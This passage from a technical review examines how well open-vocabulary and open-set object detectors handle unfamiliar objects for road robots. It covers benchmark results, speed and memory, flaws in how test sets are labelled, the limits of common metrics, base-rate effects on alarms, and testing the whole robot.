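The next table gives the average IoU on two groups of test sets. The first group uses 19 common street classes, and the second uses 58 classes in total, including cones, tunnels and animals.

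| Model | Training images | 19 classes | 58 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg | 118,000 everyday photographs, 171 classes | 32% | 32% |
| CAT-Seg | 25,000 images from a driving game, 7 classes | 48% | 48% |
| CAT-Seg | 2,975 real street scenes, 7 classes | 49% | 50% |
| S²-Corr (Zhao and colleagues) | 2,975 real street scenes, 7 classes | 56% | 53% |

CAT-Seg did better after training on seven classes from street scenes than after training on 171 classes from everyday photographs. For a robot, training images from the right setting may therefore matter more than the number of classes they cover. A developer who buys a general open-vocabulary model and gives it farm labels could get poor results.

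The scores for 58 classes are probably higher than they would be for real unfamiliar objects. In two of the four test sets, an image generator added deer, bags, umbrellas and other objects to street scenes. In bad weather, S²-Corr scored 62% on the version with added objects and 54% on an original set without them, which suggests that the added objects are fairly easy to recognise. On real pictures of roadworks, with classes such as worker, cone and barrier, it scored 42%.

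Open-vocabulary models are nearly as accurate as fixed-list models on the ordinary classes. Zhao and colleagues' model, trained on all 19 street classes, averaged 64.9% on three test sets, compared with 66.1% for the best fixed-list model.

### Very long prompt lists

A developer could type thousands of nouns and hope that one fits the object. Miller and colleagues tried this with classifiers by adding words from WordNet, a large database of English words, to the list of labels. As the list grew, the models became less accurate on the original classes and worse at rejecting objects that weren't on it. The team concluded that prompting with an entire vocabulary may not be feasible.

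Zhao and colleagues got a much better result by adding 150 names to the 19 street classes and treating every pixel that matched an added name as unknown. If the model labels a kangaroo "horse", the name is wrong, but the robot can still use the fact that this part of the image isn't road, car or person.

The comparison below is with S2M, the strongest of four specialised methods the team tested for finding unfamiliar objects on roads. Each cell gives the IoU of the marked areas, then the F1 score.

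| Test set | S2M | 19 classes plus 150 names |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (Fishyscapes version) | 31% / 35% | 36% / 42% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 68% / 65% | 76% / 74% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 78% / 60% | 83% / 70% |
| RoadAnomaly | 59% / 62% | 67% / 67% |

The long list gave better results every time, although S2M had trained with examples of objects outside the street classes and the open-vocabulary model had received only their names. The comparison leaves out some strong methods, including RbA and LR, so it doesn't show that a long list is the best approach.

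The two teams' results differ partly because they chose different words. Miller and colleagues added names related to the listed classes, and these compete with the listed names. Zhao and colleagues removed names that overlapped with the street classes. Their method also only had to separate street classes from everything else, whereas a classifier on ImageNet has to choose the exact name.

A list like this can cover many objects that the developer never thought of, because a similar name is often close enough. It can still fail when the closest name is on the street list. An upright kangaroo, for example, might match "person". It can also produce false alarms. If "teddy bear" is one of the extra names, the model could label a child in a furry costume as an unknown object.

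### Asking a language model what is there

A vision-language model that writes descriptions doesn't need a list. It could describe a scene as "a kangaroo beside the road", and the software could pass "kangaroo" to the detector as a prompt, so nobody would have to think of kangaroos in advance.

*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) combines the two kinds of model in the opposite order to search recorded drives for rare events. Its detector, YOLOE, works from about 60 human-written prompts, which include "debris", "tree branch" and "large rock", but no animals. Three vision-language models then inspect the images alongside YOLOE's list of detections, and a language model combines their reports.

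In a test on 108 difficult frames, the system found 75% of those with debris on the road, and 65% of its debris reports were right. The paper doesn't give the number of debris frames, so both figures could be based on very few examples. The figures also measure whether the system tagged the frame, not whether it located the object.

Debris had the lowest recall of the five categories in the paper's breakdown. Four of the five had a recall of 95% or less, which is hard to reconcile with the overall recall of 96.6%. The overall figure may include categories that the breakdown leaves out.

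Prompting the best single vision-language model with YOLOE's detections raised its recall from 81% to 93%, because on its own it often missed small things such as distant cones. So a free-form description can leave out an object that the robot needs to know about.

Semantic-Drive also has rules against invented objects. If only one of the three models reports a rare object and YOLOE hasn't detected it, the system marks the report for rejection or human review. This is sensible because these models sometimes report things that aren't there. But the system would also mark a correct report of a kangaroo if the other two models and YOLOE missed it.

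The output format can also bring back a fixed list, even when a model can describe objects freely. In one recording, YOLOE had no prompt for wheelchairs and labelled a wheelchair user as a cyclist, with low confidence. A vision-language model then correctly described a wheelchair user, but the final record allowed only certain categories, so the system filed the person as "cyclist in lane". A planner that accepts only three object codes would impose the same kind of limit.

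Guillen-Perez suggests that a later version could let the vision-language model propose image regions to the detector. That might recover objects that YOLOE missed, but he hasn't tested it.

### Speed and memory

Some open-vocabulary models are fast enough for driving, at least on a desktop graphics card. The table combines measurements from Zhao and colleagues and from Guillen-Perez, and adds the distance a car travels at 20 metres a second while the model processes one frame.

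| Model | Prompts | Time per frame | Distance travelled | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOE | about 60 | 0.04 s | 0.8 m | 2.1 GB |
| S²-Corr, smaller version | 19 | 0.04 s | 0.8 m | 9.2 GB |
| S²-Corr, smaller version | 150 | 0.05 s | 1.1 m | 9.2 GB |
| CAT-Seg, smaller version | 19 | 0.06 s | 1.3 m | 13.8 GB |
| CAT-Seg, smaller version | 150 | 0.18 s | 3.5 m | 13.8 GB |
| Gemma-3, one of the vision-language models | – | 8 s | 160 m | 16.5 GB |
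| Semantic-Drive, complete | about 60 | about 60 s | 1,200 m | 24 GB |

The memory figures for S²-Corr and CAT-Seg may refer to training. CAT-Seg slows down on long lists because it compares the classes with each other at each place in the image. The number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length, from 361 for 19 names to 22,500 for 150. S²-Corr goes through the names in sequence, so its computation grows only in proportion to the list's length. YOLO-World converts the prompts to vectors once and stores them, so it doesn't need the text network while the robot is moving.

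None of these measurements comes from a computer on a robot. Semantic-Drive's tests used an RTX 3090, a graphics card that draws about 350 watts at full load, more than a small battery-powered robot can usually supply. The same models would run more slowly on a smaller computer. A developer could recover some speed by shrinking the model or its images, but would probably lose accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues trained with image sizes very different from those used in the original pretraining, every model they tried did worse.

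The published error rates are therefore not error rates for robot hardware either. YOLOE's speed and memory use make it the most plausible candidate for a robot. Semantic-Drive could check recordings overnight but could not provide warnings in a moving car.

### Driving without object codes

A network trained end to end learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Guillen-Perez mentions DriveGPT4 and Waymo's EMMA as examples built on vision-language models. If such a network passes no object codes to a planner, it can't pass the wrong code for a kangaroo.

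An end-to-end network would avoid some of the failures in systems with separate stages. For example, a change of class couldn't erase an object's history, as it did at Tempe. The network might also learn to slow down for anything large on the road, because human drivers in the training data did so.

An end-to-end driving network's response still depends on its training examples. If no driver in the training data reacted to a kangaroo, the network might treat one like a pedestrian, a bush or a patch of shadow. Developers can't look up which, because the network outputs no label. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the car's behaviour to a sequence of recorded classes, but with an end-to-end network they might have had only the sensor data and the steering commands.

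The limit therefore remains, but it is hidden. It is also harder to test, because the developer has to judge the whole car's behaviour towards each unfamiliar object. Some of these models can output text explaining their decisions, but the word "pedestrian" in that text doesn't prove that the network steered as it would for a pedestrian. Guillen-Perez doesn't test any of these models on unfamiliar objects, so his work doesn't show how often they fail.

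A class list can also affect such a network through its training data. Guillen-Perez proposes using Semantic-Drive to find rare scenes for training driving models. If developers choose the scenes with a tool that has prompts for cones, branches and rocks but none for animals, the training data may include many scenes with roadworks and very few with kangaroos.

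## How far can test scores for unknown objects be trusted?

Tests for unknown objects either hide some classes of a labelled dataset during training or use pictures of unusual objects from elsewhere. Both methods can produce misleading scores, and even an accurate score can be a poor guide to how often a robot would be right when it flags an object as unknown.

### Hiding classes

In a 2021 test, Miller and colleagues hid five of Pascal VOC's 20 classes. The same method works with any large labelled dataset. The developer removes every training image that contains a hidden class, trains the detector on the rest, and runs it on the complete set of test images, where both known and hidden objects have labelled boxes. If the detector assigns a known class to a hidden object, that counts as an error.

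Removing every image that contains a hidden class also removes known objects. If "person" is hidden and "handbag" is known, most handbags go too, because someone is carrying them. Miller and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps 15 of 20 classes should check that each one also keeps at least 75% of its labelled examples. This isn't always possible when many of the classes are related.

Many researchers train a detector on Pascal VOC's 20 classes and test it on COCO, whose other 60 classes serve as the unknowns. They don't remove the unknown classes from the training images, and *Open-set object detection* points out that many VOC images contain unlabelled objects from those classes. The detector has therefore been exposed to some of the "unknown" objects before the test.

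This can affect which method looks best. The same paper's detector, OW-DETR++, finds likely objects in its training images and labels them "unknown", so it benefits if those images contain the test's unknown objects. In COCO images without known objects, it found 56% of the unknown ones, compared with 33% for an older method called OpenDet. On OpenImagesRoad, whose training images contain no unknown objects, the figures were 85% and 82%. The training images may explain much of the larger lead on COCO, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

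Hidden classes are also objects that a dataset's organisers chose to label, such as trucks and handbags, so they are unlikely to include a mattress on a motorway. Inkawhich (2024) writes in *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* that training on VOC and testing on COCO covers "a mere sliver" of the situations a detector may meet.

### Collecting unusual pictures

The second kind of test uses pictures that should contain no known class. Any known class the detector reports in them must then be wrong, so nobody has to draw boxes around the unknown objects. But without those boxes, the test can't show which objects the detector missed.

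*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) defends this limit in discussing VOS, whose test images many later papers reuse. VOS is meant to ensure that any box the software keeps shows a listed object, not to find the other objects.

Test scores also depend on how hard the chosen pictures are. According to *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), most studies use small collections that are easy to reject because they look unlike the training images. ImageNet-O has a different bias, because its creators chose pictures that fooled one network, ResNet-50. Another network may score well on them just because it makes different mistakes. In the paper's tests, every model's score fell to nearly the level of guessing as the unknown classes got harder.

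A large number of pictures may also show only a few kinds of object. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) tested a detector on 332 computer-rendered unknown objects, but they came from only three 3D models.

### Known objects in the "unknown" pictures

If a test picture that is supposed to contain only unknown objects contains a car and the detector reports a car, the test counts a correct answer as an error. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found known objects in 104 of the 1,852 pictures (5.6%) in the Open Images part of the VOS test, but these objects made up about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported.

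Removing the pictures lowered FPR95, the share of unknown objects accepted as known, by 9.9 percentage points for detectors trained on VOC and 5.6 points for those trained on BDD100K. The methods were therefore better than their published scores showed. The error is also large compared with the differences between some methods, since the two best scores in one of the paper's comparisons were less than one point apart.

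The reverse error occurs in the pictures of known objects. Wu and colleagues estimate that 17% of BDD100K's test images and 9% of VOC's contain an unlabelled object from outside the list. Developers use these images to set the rejection threshold so that 95% of the boxes keep their class. If the detector calls a camel "horse" and the rejection score flags it, that correct rejection counts as a mistake. This makes the threshold more lenient, so more unknown objects get through.

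These estimates come from a pretrained detector with over 500 classes, so they include that detector's mistakes. But people checking by hand have also found known classes in pictures meant to show only unknown ones. *In or Out?* (2023) checked 400 random pictures from each of several collections that researchers use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. In two of them, Places and Species, more than half of the pictures showed a known class. One cause was overlapping names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other pictures, a known object was in the background. The collection with the fewest known objects, a set of plant pictures, had them in only 2.5% of the pictures checked.

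### Unknown objects without labels

A correct detection can count as a false alarm if the object was never labelled. Suppose a street picture contains five traffic cones, which are not on the list, and annotators have labelled only two. If a detector marks all five as "unknown", three count as false alarms and its precision is 40%. A detector that finds only the two labelled cones has a precision of 100%.

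Missing labels can also hide mistakes. When a cone is unlabelled in the test data, the detector's recall doesn't fall if it misses the cone, and the test doesn't count a misclassified unknown object if the detector calls it a pedestrian.

Zhang and colleagues revised an existing test set, COCO-Mixed, when they developed NAN-SPOT. The original had 433 labelled unknown objects in 897 images. The team removed a few ambiguous images, such as one of a soup whose vegetables might count as separate objects. They then relabelled the rest and had a second person check the labels. The new version, COCO-Open, has 1,853 labelled unknown objects in 890 images.

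With the new labels, every detector they tested found a smaller share of the unknown objects, and the order changed:

| Detector | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|
| HYP-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1% | 39.2% |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% |
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% |

The top three are so close that the changes in their order may mean little, especially because the developers of NAN-SPOT also made the new labels. The fall of about 10 points is more informative. The first annotators probably labelled the most obvious objects, which are also the easiest to detect.

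### What counts as an unknown object?

Even careful annotators can't label every unknown object unless somebody defines "object". Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that the usual definition of an unknown object, anything that isn't on the list, doesn't work for detection. A detector has to decide which parts of a picture to box, and this definition doesn't settle whether a car's tyre should get its own box.

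They suggest counting only unknown objects within a super-class, a coarse class that also contains the known objects. A detector that has learned some animals should then report every other animal as "unknown" and ignore anything that isn't an animal. Annotators can label such objects fairly completely, so researchers can measure precision as well as recall. Tang and colleagues later used this limit for birds and vehicles.

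Hosoya and colleagues tested three specialised methods this way, along with two ordinary detectors that used a simple rule. These detectors divide the highest class score by the second highest and label the object "unknown" if the ratio is below a threshold. If the threshold is 4, scores of 0.6 for horse and 0.3 for cow give a ratio of 2, so the object is labelled "unknown". The table shows average precision on unknown objects, from 0 to 100.

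| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 0.4 |
| VOS | 6.1 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| OpenDet | 33.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 | 9.9 |
| Faster R-CNN with the simple rule | 34.2 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| FCOS with the simple rule | 41.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 4.4 |

The simple rule did best on animals and vehicles, and OpenDet did best on birds and traffic signs. No method came close to a useful score on the traffic-sign test, which simulates a car entering a region with unfamiliar signs. The simple rule also needs tuning, since its threshold ranged from 1.5 to 15 depending on the detector and dataset.

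A road robot needs several super-classes at once, so *Open-set object detection* uses several and splits each into common classes, which it treats as known, and rare ones, which it treats as unknown. It counts anything outside the super-classes as a false detection. This makes the test consistent, but the super-classes don't match the set of objects a robot has to avoid. For example, to keep indoor scenes out of OpenImagesRoad, its creators excluded every picture that contains furniture, kitchenware or a home appliance, which also rules out a picture of a street with a sofa lying in it.

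### What the common scores leave out

*Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* sorts a detector's answers by what is really there. In plain words, the possibilities are:

| Detector's answer | Background there | Unknown object there | Known object there |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | correct | missed object | missed object |
| "unknown" | false alarm | correct | class lost |
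| a known class | false object | wrong class | correct if the class matches |

Absolute open-set error, which researchers trace to the 2017 experiments by Miller and colleagues, counts the boxes that assign a known class to an unknown object. A detector that outputs no boxes for unknown objects gets a perfect score of zero. The count also grows with the number of labels. For the same PROB detector, it rose from 770 on COCO-Mixed to 1,855 on COCO-Open.

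Montoya and colleagues divide the error count by the number of labelled unknown objects to compare datasets. By this measure, PROB improved from 1.78 to 1.00 errors per object. The value can exceed 1 because a detector may draw several wrong boxes on one object.

Wilderness impact, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, measures how much unknown objects reduce precision on the known classes:

wilderness impact = precision without unknown objects / precision with them − 1

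If a detector reports 400 known objects and 360 are right, its precision is 90%. If it then reports another 50 boxes that assign known classes to unknown objects, its precision falls to 360/450, or 80%. The wilderness impact is 0.125, which equals the 50 new errors divided by the original 400 reports.

Because of that division, a worse detector can get a better score. If the detector had made 100 more mistakes on pictures without unknown objects, the wilderness impact would be 50/500, or 0.10. The score also depends on the ratio of unknown to known objects in the test set, and it doesn't measure how many unknown objects the detector missed.

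Researchers usually report absolute open-set error and wilderness impact at a single setting each. Hosoya and colleagues found that absolute open-set error typically includes every box with a confidence of at least 0.05, far below what a robot would normally accept. Wilderness impact uses the setting at which the detector finds 80% of the known objects. When Hosoya and colleagues varied the confidence threshold, the ranking of the methods changed.

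Average precision for unknowns covers all score thresholds. The test ranks every "unknown" box by its score and calculates the precision at each box that correctly marks an unknown object. If there are two such objects and the ranked boxes are right, wrong and right, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83. An object the detector never finds contributes zero to the average. This measure penalises missed objects and false alarms, but it requires every unknown object in the test images to be labelled.

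Average precision gives no credit for finding an unknown object but labelling it as a known class. On pictures with only unknown objects, OW-DETR++ had a recall of 85% but an average precision of 9. *Open-set object detection* adds two measures. One ignores classes, and the same detector scored 56 on it. The other accepts any known class from the right super-class, such as "aeroplane" for a helicopter, and the detector scored 38 on it. The score of 56 is the most relevant of the three for a planner that needs only the presence of an object.

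A detector can also score well by ignoring unfamiliar objects. Wu and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector to treat pictures of such objects as background. On 2,000 new test pictures, the number of false reports fell from 1,367 to 218, and to 127 with an added rejection score, while accuracy on the known classes fell by only about one point. This would help a car that brakes for pedestrians who aren't there, but a robot using this detector would need lidar or another method to find unfamiliar objects.

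### One unknown object in 10,000

Suppose one in every 10,000 objects that a robot detects is unknown. Its alarm catches 95% of the unknown objects and also goes off for 5% of the known ones. Among 10,000 objects, it gives 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 500 false ones. Only 0.2% of its alarms are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *π* is the share of objects that are unknown, *r* is the alarm's recall on them, and *f* is the share of known objects that set it off. The usual test setting, which lets 95% of known objects keep their class, fixes *f* at 5%. For half of the alarms to be right, the alarm could go off for only about one known object in 10,500.

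This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many unknown objects. In COCO-Open, 27% of the labelled objects are unknown, and the same alarm would be right 88% of the time. OpenDet showed a similar effect on OpenImagesRoad. Its average precision on unknown objects was 45 on pictures that contained only unknown objects, but 9 on the full test set, where known objects could also set off false alarms. Its recall also fell, from 82% to 72%, so false alarms account for only part of the drop.

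The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. A developer can estimate the real rate by recording ordinary drives and having people check a random sample of the objects. If unknown objects are very rare, the sample has to be large.

### Using several frames and the robot's path

A tracker lets the software wait to raise an alarm until the same object has looked unfamiliar in several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three frames in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125% (0.05³). Recall would fall from 95% to 86%, and about 41% of the alarms would be correct.

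But errors in successive frames aren't independent, because the object, the light and the angle barely change. Wu and colleagues found that the software rated some known birds with unusual shapes or colours as more unfamiliar than most of the unknown objects. Taking another picture a tenth of a second later wouldn't change that.

Suppose 4% of known objects look unfamiliar in every frame, and random errors account for the rest of the 5% that are wrongly flagged. Requiring an alarm in three frames removes nearly all the random errors but leaves the 4%, so still only about 0.2% of the alarms are correct. Misses also persist, because a kangaroo that looks like a pedestrian in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

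Views from different distances or angles are more useful because the object's appearance changes between them. A second type of sensor can also help, since a strange coat doesn't change a person's lidar outline much. But waiting for two extra frames at 10 frames a second takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres a second travels 4 metres.

The software can also limit alarms to objects in the robot's path. If one in 50 detected objects is in the path, the 500 false alarms fall to about 10. The robot then makes far fewer needless stops, although the share of alarms that are correct stays the same unless unknown objects are more common in the path than elsewhere. Some of the remaining false alarms are harmless, because the car has to brake for a pedestrian who steps in front of it whether the label is "pedestrian" or "unknown".

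This filter depends on predicting where objects will move. A kangaroo at the roadside isn't in the car's path until it jumps, and the Uber car at Tempe ignored "other" objects that weren't directly in its path. A wider zone catches more of these animals but also brings back false alarms from wheelie bins and parked trailers.

### Testing the whole robot

Image tests usually leave out the rest of the robot. Zhang and colleagues note that vehicles in use often rely on several sensors and cautious responses such as an emergency stop. A robot may therefore avoid a crate that its camera software missed. It may also hit a crate that the software detected, because the planner discarded the detection or braked too late.

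A test of the whole robot would measure how many hazards it misses, how many needless stops it makes and how far it drives. Distance matters because a robot can avoid collisions by barely moving. Testers should take all three measurements with the same software settings. Otherwise a developer could report few misses from a cautious setting and few needless stops from a less cautious one. Missed hazards should include passing too close and braking too late, as well as collisions.

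Ordinary driving is a practical way to measure needless stops. A robot would have to drive about 300 kilometres without a needless stop to show, with 95% confidence, that it makes fewer than one per 100 kilometres. This figure comes from the same rule that gave about 300 encounters with kangaroos. People would still have to agree on which stops were needless.

Missed hazards are too rare to measure through ordinary driving. If a robot meets a dangerous unknown object once every 10,000 kilometres, it must drive 3 million kilometres to meet 300 of them. Testers can instead place soft replicas of such objects on a closed track and vary the object, its position, the light and the robot's speed.

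If testers recorded the boxes, classes and forecasts from each run, they could see which part of the software had failed. They should also keep the objects secret until the test. Once developers know that the test includes a mattress, they can add mattresses to the training data, and the next test will need a different object.
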